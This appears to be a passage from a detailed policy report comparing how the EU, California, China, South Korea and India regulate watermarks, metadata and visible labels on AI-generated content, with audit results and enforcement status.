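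Experiments suggest that labels have an effect when people see them. Trattner, Forstner and colleagues ran an online experiment and give the result in the title of their paper, *C2PA Provenance Labels Increase Trust in Digital News Platforms Across Western Countries*. An earlier study, described by the Norwegian newsroom project Project Reynir (2025), found that provenance information raised trust most among people who already used the news brand, whereas a BBC study had found the opposite. The Washington Post cites research by Dilrukshi Gamage and Arosha Bandara in which labelling content as AI-generated effectively told people it was fake.

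More trust is an improvement only if the label deserves it, and *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) stresses that a valid credential is only as reliable as its signer. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026) also criticises what the check covers. The standard is meant to detect changes to the credential and to certain parts of the file, but signers can exclude other parts, and changes there can go unnoticed. Critics of the standard also say that promotional material has overstated what C2PA can do.

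Experiments also show people the label directly, which platforms often don't. In the Post's test, viewers had to click to see YouTube's notice. LinkedIn puts a small tag in the corner of the picture, and users have to tap it for details, according to the marketing agency Hiebing. There is very little public evidence about how many do. To extend the invented example, if one viewer in twenty tapped the tag and every picture had the same number of viewers, fewer than 0.5% of all views would lead to someone reading the details. Viewers can read an "AI-generated" label on the picture itself without tapping anything.

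Publishers are still testing what works. In October 2026, the British government began a trial of credentials on some of its own content to help people recognise genuine government material (Government Communications, *Content Credentials*).

Partial labelling may also lead people who often see AI labels on Instagram to assume that unlabelled pictures are real. In Indicator's test, that assumption would have been wrong for 90 of the 105 images. Maurice Jakesch, who studies how people respond to AI content, warned in Indicator's second audit that inconsistent labels could have unexpected effects on trust online.

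## What do the laws require, and what do they leave to a setting?

A legislature has the same four options for a provenance signal as a company. It can require the signal to be always on, require it by default but let users opt out, make companies offer it to users who want it, or leave it out of the law. The EU, California and China have chosen differently, and each treats some signals more strictly than others. The table shows what the product's maker must do, unless a cell names someone else.

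| Signal | EU | California | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-readable mark on AI images, audio and video | Locked on | Locked on for generators with over 1 million monthly users | Locked on, as metadata in the file |
| Machine-readable mark on AI text | Locked on, but the Code of Practice exempts text under 200 tokens from watermarking | Not mentioned | Locked on in files; a watermark is only encouraged |
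| Visible label on AI images, audio and video | Encouraged as an option; professional users must label deepfakes | Must be offered | On, and the provider may omit it at the user's request |
| Visible label on AI text | Encouraged as an option; professional users must label some published text | Not mentioned | On, and the provider may omit it at the user's request |
| Marks on source code | Exempt | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
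| Co-author trailer | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Machine-readable mark on ordinary photographs | Not mentioned | On with an opt-out, for devices first produced from 2028 | Not mentioned |

### Europe's duty to mark

Article 50(2) of the AI Act requires providers to mark the audio, images, video and text that their systems generate, and to make sure that people can detect the marks. This duty applies whatever the user wants. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) give the example of a deepfake for a personal Christmas card. The person who makes the card doesn't have to label it, but the provider must still mark the picture.

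The guidelines are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission approved the text just thirteen days before the duty began, and the guidelines were to apply only after formal adoption in all the EU's languages, according to the European Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026).

The Act places the duty on whoever supplies an AI system, such as a chatbot, and not on the maker of the model inside it. This helps explain why OpenAI and Mistral can leave the text watermark off by default for developers who use their APIs. A company that builds such a model into its own branded chatbot is very likely the provider of that chatbot, according to Barnes & Thornburg. It then has to mark the output, though it can use the model maker's watermark. A developer who leaves the API's default alone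 could therefore break European law without noticing. The law firm Slaughter and May (2026) notes that the first draft of the Code of Practice would have placed firm obligations on model makers who signed it, but the final version only encourages them to mark output.

The Act also covers providers outside the EU if people use their output there. The European Commission makes an exception for incidental or unforeseeable use, but only for systems that are not on the EU market. ChatGPT is on that market, so the exception gives OpenAI little support for marking text only for users in the EU, although it doesn't clearly rule this out.

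A provider doesn't have to mark content if its system only performs standard editing, if the system doesn't substantially alter the user's material or its meaning, or if the law authorises the system for fighting crime. The guidelines count correcting grammar, removing dust spots from a photograph and colouring a black-and-white film as minor changes. They don't count summarising a text as minor, or removing a person from a photograph in a way that changes its meaning.

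The guidelines also count translation as a minor change, so EU law doesn't require a watermark on a translation, though Claude adds one. The exception doesn't give users a right to unmarked text, so Anthropic can mark more than the Act requires.

### Europe's duty to label

Article 50(4) applies to deployers, the people and organisations that use AI professionally. They must disclose deepfakes, and also AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. They can't rely on the provider's hidden mark, because people must be able to notice the disclosure without any special tool.

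The European Commission reads "deepfake" broadly. A picture of an invented person who could plausibly exist counts. An advertisement in which AI makes a product look better than it is can also count. But a picture of a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower doesn't count, because nobody would take it for real. In an evidently artistic or satirical work, the deployer still has to disclose the deepfake but can do so in a way that doesn't spoil the work.

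A private person who posts a deepfake on social media has no duty to label it. If the person regularly earns money from the activity, it becomes professional and the duty applies, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. It may be hard to tell whether a hobby account that has started to make money counts as professional.

Text has a large exception. The deployer doesn't have to label it if a person has reviewed it or an editor has controlled it, and someone holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. The European Commission requires the review to address the substance and at least check the facts, so a spelling check isn't enough. The exception also lapses if AI makes a substantive change after the editor has approved the text. If a newspaper's editor approves an AI-written article and AI then rewrites it for the paper's app,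 the app's version needs a label or another review.

These examples, mostly from the guidelines, show how differently the two duties work:

| Content | Must the provider mark it? | Must the publisher label it? |
|---|---|---|
| A fake video of a politician's speech, made by a company | Yes | Yes |
| The same video, posted by a private person | Yes | No |
| A sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower | Yes | No |
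| An AI summary of an article about a town council, on a newspaper's website | Yes | Only without human review and editorial responsibility |
| An AI translation of a human-written news article | No | Apparently only without human review and editorial responsibility |
| A news summary that only the chatbot's user sees | Yes | No |
| Program code | No | No |

A provider can mark everything automatically, but the deployer has to decide in each case whether the content is a deepfake, whether its topic is of public interest, and whether the review was thorough enough. Even if everyone obeyed the law, far more AI content would have a hidden mark than a visible label.

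### "Will", "encouraged" and "may" in the Code of Practice

The European Commission's Code of Practice, published on 10 June 2026, describes one way to comply with both duties. It uses "will" for measures that signatories must carry out, "encouraged" for voluntary measures it recommends, and "may" for voluntary measures or a choice of method. Signing is voluntary, but a company that signs must accept every commitment in the section for providers or the section for deployers, according to the European Commission's *Signing the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content* (2026). A company that doesn't sign must show compliance in another way and can expect more requests for information.

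The wording for hidden marks is "will". Images, audio and video normally need two layers, digitally signed metadata and an imperceptible watermark, because no single technique yet meets all the Act's requirements. Text in a file format that can hold metadata, such as a PDF or a Word document, normally needs both too. Free-form text, such as an answer in a chat window, can't carry metadata, so it needs only the watermark. Text shorter than 200 tokens doesn't need a watermark, because existing techniques can't mark it with even basic reliability. A 500-token chatbot answer needs a watermark in the chat window and both layers if exported as a PDF, while a 150-token answer in the chat window needs neither.

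Under Measure 1.2, signatories also promise not to remove marks. When a user gives their system a file to transform, they will keep its existing metadata as far as technically feasible. They will forbid users to remove or tamper with metadata, though makers of open-source systems only have to mention this as good practice in their documentation. They also won't sell or promote tools meant to defeat machine-readable marks. These promises don't cover visible logos, so Google's switch for removing Gemini's sparkle doesn't conflict with Measure 1.2.

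Under the Code, the visible label is only "encouraged". Measure 1.4 lets a provider offer a function for users to add a label "at their own discretion" when the system generates the content. Slaughter and May gives the example of a retailer that uses another company's AI to make a marketing campaign and should be able to add the label with the same tool. The Code itself allows a generator to have the label on by default, off by default or not at all.

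Deployers therefore have no default setting to help them meet their duty. A marketing employee who makes a deepfake with a tool that has no label function has to remember the law, find an icon and place it correctly. The Code makes the last two steps easier by supplying a free EU icon and setting rules for any equivalent, which must show the letters "AI" and be noticeable without a click. For audio, the deployer normally adds a short spoken notice at the start. YouTube's label in the Washington Post's test would probably not have satisfied these rules, because viewers had to click to see it.

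The Code's rules on detection are stricter. Signatories must offer a free detector, though services with fewer than a million monthly users may charge people who make very large numbers of requests. The detector must be available to anyone who might see the content, but signatories may limit detectors for free-form text to verified experts until the technology improves. By 2 February 2027, signatories must also make their watermark detectors work together. One option is to hide a "signpost" in the content that software can read to find the right company's detector, so nobody has to run the same picture through all of them.

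European rules keep information about the creator out of AI marking by default. The European Commission says that providers should not process such information to mark content. The Code allows it in the metadata only if it is strictly necessary or the user asks for it. A rule like this would have protected the filmmaker in WITNESS's story, but the European rules don't cover her ordinary editing software, which isn't an AI system that generates content.

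### Could a co-author trailer satisfy any of this?

A trailer is machine-readable, because software can find and extract the line. But Article 50(2) also requires marks to be robust and reliable, as far as technically feasible, and a trailer is easy to delete or fake. Trailers are not among the Code's main techniques, which are signed metadata and watermarks.

A trailer doesn't need to meet these tests for the code itself, because the European Commission excludes source code from Article 50(2), along with comments that form an integral part of it. The status of commit messages is less clear, because they are written in ordinary language and aren't part of the program. Commentaries on the draft guidelines from Conventus Law and in William Fry's *Part 1 AI Act Articles 50(1) and 50(2) Transparency Obligations* concluded that comments were exempt but separate explanations and documentation were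 not. The final guidelines don't mention commit messages. This rarely matters, because a typical message from Claude Code has about 100 tokens, half the length at which the Code requires a watermark.

If pull request descriptions count as ordinary text, the tool's provider would have to watermark the longer ones, and a visible line such as "Generated with Claude Code" would not be enough. The guidelines exempt strictly technical output that only a limited group of professionals inside the organisation will see, which might cover a private project but would not cover a public one on GitHub.

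The separate duty in Article 50(1) may suit the trailer better. It requires providers to make sure people know when they are interacting directly with an AI system, unless this is obvious. The European Commission considers it obvious for coding assistants available only to professional developers. But a coding agent can also exchange messages with people who didn't choose to use it, such as a project maintainer who comments on its pull request. Under the guidelines, an agent should disclose both that it is artificial and whom it is acting for. The cloud agents from GitHub and Cursor already record both in their commits by naming the agent as author and the user as co-author. If a programmer submits the agent's work and answers the comments personally, the maintainer is dealing with the programmer, so this duty doesn't apply.

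None of the laws in the table specifically requires a co-author trailer, and none appears to prohibit a company from turning it off by default or a programmer from deleting it.

### California requires one mark and the offer of another

Senate Bill 942 created California's AI Transparency Act in 2024. Assembly Bill 853 postponed its start from 1 January to 2 August 2026, the same date as the European duties, and added rules for other companies (California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act*). The first phase covers generative AI systems that are publicly accessible in California and have more than a million monthly visitors or users anywhere in the world. It applies to images, video and audio but not to text.

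These companies must put a latent disclosure in everything their systems generate. As far as is feasible and reasonable, it must identify the company, the system and its version, the time of creation and the individual piece of content. Users have no right to refuse it. Companies only have to offer the manifest disclosure as an option, according to AI Law Wiki's *California AI Transparency Act*.

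The Act doesn't specify whether that option should be on or off by default. Gemini's label, which users can remove, and ChatGPT's, which users can request, both seem to comply, though a court might question whether a company has offered the option if users have to think to request it. The number of labeled pictures may therefore still depend mostly on the company's default.

When the Act took effect, legislators were considering Senate Bill 1000, which would remove the visible option and extend the Act to providers below the million-user threshold, according to TechInformed's *California AI Transparency Act becomes operative*.

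California also requires licensees of a company's system to keep the disclosure feature, according to *California AI Transparency Act (2024)*, an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws. From 1 January 2027, sites that host generative AI systems for download may not knowingly offer ones that lack the required disclosures. This could affect the open-weight models on Hugging Face, where the 2025 audit found marks from only two of ten systems. The European guidelines exempt the provider of an open-source component, such as a model, if the component isn't itself an AI system.

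The two jurisdictions differ most on platforms. The European Commission "strongly" encourages social networks to preserve marks, but the AI Act doesn't require this of networks that only distribute other people's content. According to the news organisation CalMatters, California will require large platforms from 2027 to detect provenance data, show it to users, and let them view or download it instead of removing it. Credentials are most often lost at these steps.

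California's platform rule covers only data that follows widely adopted specifications from an established standards body. C2PA's records probably qualify, but Apple's own system for photographs may not. The rule also can't restore a credential that an editing program has already deleted.

### Cameras that sign by default

California's rule for cameras comes closest to legislating a default. It applies to any device first produced for sale on or after 1 January 2028 that can record photographs, video or sound, including phones. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), the manufacturer must give the user the option to include a latent disclosure, and the device must embed one by default. Together, these duties mean the disclosure is on unless the user turns it off.

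The disclosure contains the manufacturer's name, the device's name and version, and the time and date. It doesn't have to name the photographer. CalMatters adds that the default applies only when feasible.

If the rule works as written, Canon and Apple could no longer ship new models in California with signing switched off, as they did with the EOS R5 Mark II and iPhone 18 Pro. But manufacturers could go on selling existing models unchanged, and people keep cameras for a long time, so many photographs would still lack a credential for years after 2028.

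### China lets users ask for an unlabelled copy

China's *Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content* have applied since 1 September 2025. Providers must put a hidden label in the metadata of the files they generate, with details such as the provider's name and a content number. The measures encourage watermarks but don't require them. Many services, including chatbots, face-swapping apps and generators of realistic voices or scenes, must also add a visible or audible label. If they let users download or copy the output, they must include that label.

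Under Article 9 of the measures, a provider may supply content without the visible label if a user asks for it, but the hidden label stays in the file. The provider's user agreement must first make clear that the user is responsible for labelling the content. The provider must also log who received it and keep the log for at least six months.

The Chinese opt-out is unusual because it puts the user on record, whereas turning off Google's sparkle just takes a few seconds. People who want a clean picture for an ordinary commercial reason probably won't mind. Someone planning a fraud has more to fear from the log, but can ask for the labelled picture and crop out the label, although the measures prohibit malicious removal.

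In China, a visible label may be added back when the user publishes the picture, whatever the generator's setting. Platforms must check a file's metadata for the hidden label and add a prominent notice if they find one. Users must declare AI-made content when they post it, and if the metadata has no label, the platform must describe the declared content as possibly AI-made. If the platform finds other signs of AI, it must describe the content as suspected of being AI-made.

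### South Korea and India

South Korea's AI Basic Act requires companies that offer generative AI to indicate that its output is AI-made. The Act's implementing decree generally lets them choose between a mark people can perceive and a machine-readable one, but a company that uses a machine-readable mark must tell users at least once that AI made the content. For images, sound and video that people could easily mistake for reality, the notice must be one they can clearly recognise.

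India's amended rules for online services are stricter. Services that let people make realistic synthetic images, audio or video must label them prominently and, where technically feasible, add permanent metadata. They may not let users remove either, so the visible label cannot be an optional setting. This would explain why Google's Flow adds its visible mark automatically in India.

### Dates and penalties

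| Law | Duties begin | Highest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| China's measures | 1 September 2025 | No fine of their own; regulators apply existing laws |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | 22 January 2026 | 30 million won (about $20,000), with a grace period of at least a year |
| India's amended rules | 20 February 2026 | The service can lose its legal protection for users' content |
| EU, Article 50 | 2 August 2026 | €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover |
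| California, AI generators | 2 August 2026 | $5,000 per violation, with each day counted separately |
| California, platforms and hosting sites | 1 January 2027 | $5,000 per violation |
| California, capture devices | 1 January 2028 | $5,000 per violation |

The EU gave providers until 2 December 2026 to mark the output of systems that were already on the market before 2 August. Deployers got no transition period. Neither group has to mark or label content generated before August, except for text on a matter of public interest that is published after the duty began. That text needs a label unless it qualifies for the human-review exception.

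For most companies, the maximum European fine is the higher of the two figures. For small and medium-sized companies it is the lower one, and Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, notes that the marking rule treats somewhat larger "small mid-cap" companies the same way. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could therefore be fined up to €300 million, while a start-up with a turnover of €2 million could be fined at most €60,000.

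In California, a single violation lasting a whole year would cost a generator's owner about $1.8 million (365 × $5,000). The total could be far higher if a court treated every unmarked picture as a separate violation. For a large AI company, the European fine is the greater threat if the California penalty covers a single violation, but it may not be if each picture counts separately.

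## What changed after marking became a legal duty?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Mistral all gave the European law as their reason for marking text, but a company's own explanation is weak evidence of its motives. Comparisons are better evidence, although all the available ones are flawed. The grace period for systems already on the EU market ended on 2 December 2026, as Jarovsky notes, so for four months a company could lawfully leave an older model's output unmarked. Companies had also known since 2024 that the duty was coming, so the law may be part of the reason for marks they added well before August.

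### The same companies before and after August

Marking changed most for text, where three of Google's rivals adopted watermarks within four months. OpenAI is the most convincing case of the law's influence, since its published reasons for holding back a watermark still applied when it announced one in October. The legal duty was new, and because it also covered OpenAI's rivals, it reduced the risk of losing users to an unmarked chatbot. The comparison can't show whether the duty itself or the reduced risk mattered more, though both came from the law.

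Image marking changed much less, since most large generators already marked their output. In the 2025 audit of 50 generators by Rijsbosch and colleagues, eight of the ten companies with their own models added a machine-readable mark. *Drowning in AI Slop* (Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues, 2026) reports such a mark in output from nine of ten popular generators tested on 21 September 2026. The two lists of companies differ, so the change from eight to nine means little.

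xAI replaced ordinary metadata with signed Content Credentials between the 2025 audit and August 2026, although it hasn't signed the EU's Code of Practice. Meta has signed the code, but the picture the researchers made with its generator in September had only an ordinary metadata field and no watermark they could detect. Meta may have been using the transition period, which still had ten weeks to run.

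### Who signed the Code, and does it show?

On 18 November 2026 the European Commission counted 266 organisations that had signed the Code. Of these, 103 had signed the marking section and 219 the labelling section, so 56 had signed both. At the end of July about 190 organisations had signed, 82 of them the marking section.

Well-known companies that haven't signed the marking section include xAI, Midjourney, Adobe, Amazon, Apple, Stability AI, Runway, Luma, ElevenLabs, Suno, Alibaba and ByteDance, which owns the video editor CapCut. Black Forest Labs has signed but its close rival Stability AI hasn't, and the avatar maker Synthesia has signed but its close rival HeyGen hasn't.

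The count of 103 signatories is a poor measure of how much of the market the Code covers, because firms that sell marking or detection tools can also sign, and the list includes the airline Lufthansa and Barcelona's provincial council. Not signing isn't a breach, but companies that sign are legally presumed to comply with Article 50(2) (Verfassungsblog, 2026).

The September test makes it possible to compare the two groups, using the marks that the researchers found in each of 17 files:

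| Group | Files | Any machine-readable mark | Both Content Credentials and a detectable watermark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signatories (Google, Meta, OpenAI) | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Not on the list (Adobe, CapCut, Grok, HappyHorse, Kling AI, Luma, Runway) | 12 | 10 | 1 |

The two files without a machine-readable mark came from Luma, which had put a visible logo on them. Signatories promise two layers of marking for images and video, so any effect of signing should appear in the last column. Three out of five is better than one out of twelve, but the numbers are tiny, and Google used both kinds of mark before the Code existed. Companies that already comply have the least to lose by signing. The researchers' tools also couldn't read every watermark, so they may have missed some.

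Even with a large sample, comparing companies that signed the Code with those that haven't would show only what the Code adds, not the effect of the law, because Article 50 covers both groups.

### The same product on two sides of a border

The clearest comparison so far comes from OpenAI, which marks text by default only in the EU, as Southern (2026) describes in *OpenAI To Watermark ChatGPT Text In The EU, Opens API Opt-In*. Without changing any settings, an eligible ChatGPT user in Lyon gets marked text while a user in Geneva doesn't. The company and the product are the same, so the difference must come largely from the law, which here works by changing a default.

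This comparison is limited because it relies on OpenAI's announcement. Nobody seems to have published a test of text from both sides of the border, and only approved groups can use OpenAI's text detector.

*Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) treats this as a general problem and sorts claims about text watermarks by what it would take to settle each one. Anyone can check whether Claude's text contains hidden characters, and so far people have found none. To find out whether the watermark makes Claude write worse, researchers would need matched answers with and without it, which only Anthropic can supply. A company could also trace a text to its source by secretly using a different key for each customer, without adding anything to the words. No outside experiment could detect this, so checking for it would take an independent audit of how the company manages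 its keys.

Nemecek and colleagues also tested the open-source version of SynthID-Text on two open-weight models. In prose, the watermark changed the results no more than changing the random seed did. In code, it lowered correctness by three percentage points on one model and had no measurable effect on correctness on the other. Detection in code was hardly better than chance. The versions that companies run may differ from the one tested.

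Visible labels also vary by country. Where Gemini's sparkle is mandatory, the law determines whether it appears, while elsewhere that depends on Google's default and how many users change it.

A legal duty can also affect people outside the country that imposed it. In the September test, files from the Chinese generators HappyHorse and Kling AI had a metadata field called "AIGC", which looks like the hidden label that China has required since September 2025. The testers worked at universities in the Netherlands and Switzerland, but their files had the field because the companies had applied one country's rule to everyone. Text that Claude writes for a user in Brazil carries a watermark for the same reason.

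### Signals with no duty behind them

The law doesn't cover co-author trailers, so they can serve as a rough control for its effect. OpenAI announced that Codex would watermark EU users' text by default, but the Codex trailer is probably still off by default. Anthropic doesn't let Claude Code users turn off the watermark, but they can still turn off the trailer. If a general shift in attitudes to disclosure had caused the new watermarks, one might expect stricter trailer settings at the same time. The known changes to trailer defaults in 2026, at OpenAI, Cursor and Microsoft, all came before June.

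This control is imperfect because companies might treat trailers and watermarks differently whatever the law said. A trailer names the tool to everyone who reads the commit, whereas most people can't see a watermark. Claude Code's trailer was also already on by default, so Anthropic could have made it stricter only by preventing users from turning it off.

### One software change or thousands of decisions

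Providers build in a mark once, while publishers have to remember every label. An invented example shows how much this difference can matter. Suppose five companies each make a fifth of all AI pictures, and four of them build in a mark. Then 80% of new pictures are marked, whatever their users know or want. Suppose also that 1,000 marketing departments publish equal numbers of deepfakes. If 70% of the departments know about the labelling duty and remember it 80% of the time, 56% of the deepfakes get a label (0.70 × 0.80). An information campaign that reached every department would raise this only to 80%.

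Publishers also have a reason not to disclose that media is AI-generated. Uuk cites Walter Pasquarelli of the University of Cambridge, who points to evidence that engagement falls significantly once people know. Platforms add little pressure to disclose. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026), a study of 40 platforms' policies, reports that only a few do more than add a label themselves when users break disclosure rules.

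The Code's count of 219 labelling signatories does not measure how many publishers comply, because the duty covers every organisation in the EU that publishes deepfakes professionally. The list also has separate entries for seven offices of the advertising network McCann and seven of Universal Media.

### What the audits measured

The survey by Rijsbosch and colleagues is the closest thing to an audit of European labelling. At the end of August 2026 they collected 10,722 posts from Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube, using search words on risky topics, such as "war", "police" and "climate", and others about AI itself. Three of the researchers examined a random 500 by hand and judged 75 to be deepfakes under criteria drawn from the European Commission's guidelines. Of these, 43 came from the searches on risky topics. Only 14 of the 43 (33%) had a platform label, and only one had a caption in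 which the poster mentioned AI.

The 33% figure is not a compliance rate, and the researchers say they were not assessing legal compliance. Private individuals, whom the AI Act exempts, probably posted many of the deepfakes, and many of the collected posts predate the August duty. On Instagram and TikTok, where the data showed who had added a label, only about 40% of labels came from the person posting, so most labels there don't show that a publisher remembered a rule. The count may also miss the most convincing fakes, because the researchers required clear visual signs of AI.

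A proper audit would follow professional accounts and count the labels on deepfakes posted since 2 August, but nobody seems to have published one. Auditing text would be even harder, because whether a newspaper must label an AI-written article depends on whether an editor reviewed it, which readers can't see.

Platforms themselves have improved. The next table compares Indicator's March upload test, which used files from Google, Meta and OpenAI, with the September one:

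| Platform | Labelled in March | Labelled in September, same three companies | Labelled in September, all ten generators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 15 of 105 images | 5 of 5 | 14 of 17 |
| TikTok | About a third | 3 of 5 | 10 of 17 |
| YouTube | About half | 1 of 2 | 5 of 8 |
| X | Not tested | 4 of 5 | 7 of 17 |

Instagram's improvement is too large to be due to sampling chance, but Article 50 may not be the cause, because it doesn't require social networks to read marks. Since before 2026, the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, has listed prominent markings for deepfakes as one way for the largest platforms to reduce risks. California's platform duty, due in January 2027, may also have encouraged Instagram to improve. YouTube's share of labelled posts rose sharply for videos uploaded in the summer of 2026, but YouTube had introduced a new detection system in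 May.

David Evan Harris, who helped write California's law, told Indicator that the March results showed the companies' voluntary commitments "cannot be taken seriously". Instagram has improved since then, apparently without a direct legal duty to do so, which is weak evidence against his view unless the platform was preparing for such a duty.

The main evidence from California itself is still the August test in Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools*, which found no dedicated public detector at seven of the 13 large providers. The test is a snapshot from the first weeks and covered only one of several duties.

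Senate Bill 1000, which California's legislators were still considering when the Act took effect, became law on 30 September with immediate effect, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026). It removed the threshold of a million monthly users, so the Act now covers anyone who makes a generative AI system publicly accessible in California. Small generators without European users would be a good test of the law, because the Californian duty began to apply to them on a known date and the European one doesn't apply.

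China has the oldest of these labelling duties, but the least published evidence about it. According to *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026), China's measures cover AI providers, platforms, app distributors and users. There seems to be no published independent audit of how well Chinese platforms comply.

### Enforcement so far

No regulator appears to have announced an investigation or a fine under Article 50 by early December 2026. Poland's digital ministry opened an AI office on 28 October, according to *欧盟AI内容强制“打标”今起生效，未标记最高罚全球营收3%* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. The article cites the ministry and describes the office as the EU's first fully established national AI enforcement body. The office can inspect companies, order them to correct a breach or stop using a system, and fine them directly. If Poland was first, no EU country had a fully established enforcement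 body during the first twelve weeks of the duty.

In California, the attorney general, city attorneys and county counsel can bring cases under the Act, according to Compliance Week. Individuals can't sue under it (Morgan Lewis, *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative*, 2026).

Large companies began marking text before any regulator is known to have fined anyone. They may have expected penalties, or preferred not to break the law openly. If they acted out of fear of fines, compliance could weaken after a few years without a case, particularly among smaller companies that get little scrutiny.

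A regulator would also struggle to check a hidden watermark in text without the company's help. Nemecek and colleagues recommend accredited audits, a shared test protocol and disclosure of how each company has configured its watermark. They warn that without these steps, marking could become an "empty compliance ritual".

### Do hidden marks inform anyone?

*Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark* (Ball, 2026) calls the European approach "Machine-Only Transparency". A company can fully meet its marking duty while someone who receives a marked picture in a group chat learns nothing from the mark. Scott Aaronson, whose 2022 proposal underlies Claude's watermark, told the news site EUobserver that he was "gratified" that the law had passed but "disappointed" that the public had no effective detection tools (Byrne, 2026, *Despite the EU AI Act's watermarking rule*).

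Checking can become harder as more companies mark their output, because each watermark needs its own detector. Hof (2026), in *AI watermarking has a decentralisation problem*, imagines a hundred companies that all run the same open model, such as DeepSeek, and each mark its output with their own key. If each detector wrongly flagged 1% of human-written texts, and the errors were independent, a human-written text would have a 63% chance of being flagged by at least one (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰).

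The usual reply is that hidden marks are meant for software, which can turn them into something people can see. This already works in part for pictures and videos. In September the four platforms automatically labelled 36 of the 59 files uploaded to them, and without marks they would have had much less information to work with. Pasquarelli expects AI companies to need the platforms' help to make marks visible. The Code's signatories have until February 2027 to make their watermark detectors work together, which should reduce Hof's problem among companies that have signed. The reply is much weaker for text, because no large platform seems to turn text watermarks into labels yet.

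### Can a law reach people who ignore it?

Anyone who wants to deceive can use a model that adds no mark, or try to strip the mark out. Nemecek and colleagues report that soon after Anthropic disclosed its watermark, a GitHub tool that claimed to remove it collected more than 10,000 stars within a week, although nobody had published evidence that it worked. In the platform survey, posts found through AI-related search words were generally more likely to have a label than posts on risky topics. One possible explanation, according to Rijsbosch and colleagues, is that people who mention AI openly are less inclined to strip the signals from their files.

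Defenders of the law can reply that most AI content comes from people with nothing to hide and companies that add marks. Ten of the twelve files from generators outside the Code had a mark. Marking this content makes the rest easier to judge, though it has a drawback.

Suppose people share 1,000 real photographs and 1,000 AI pictures, 50 of which are meant to deceive. If a law leads to marks on 900 of the 950 harmless AI pictures but on only five of the deceptive ones, 1,095 pictures remain unmarked, and 95 of them are AI-made. The AI share among unmarked pictures falls from 50% to about 9%, so viewers have good reason to trust an unmarked picture more than before. But 45 of the unmarked pictures are deceptive, which raises the deceptive share from 2.5% (50 of 2,000) to about 4%, and the people who made those pictures benefit from the extra trust.
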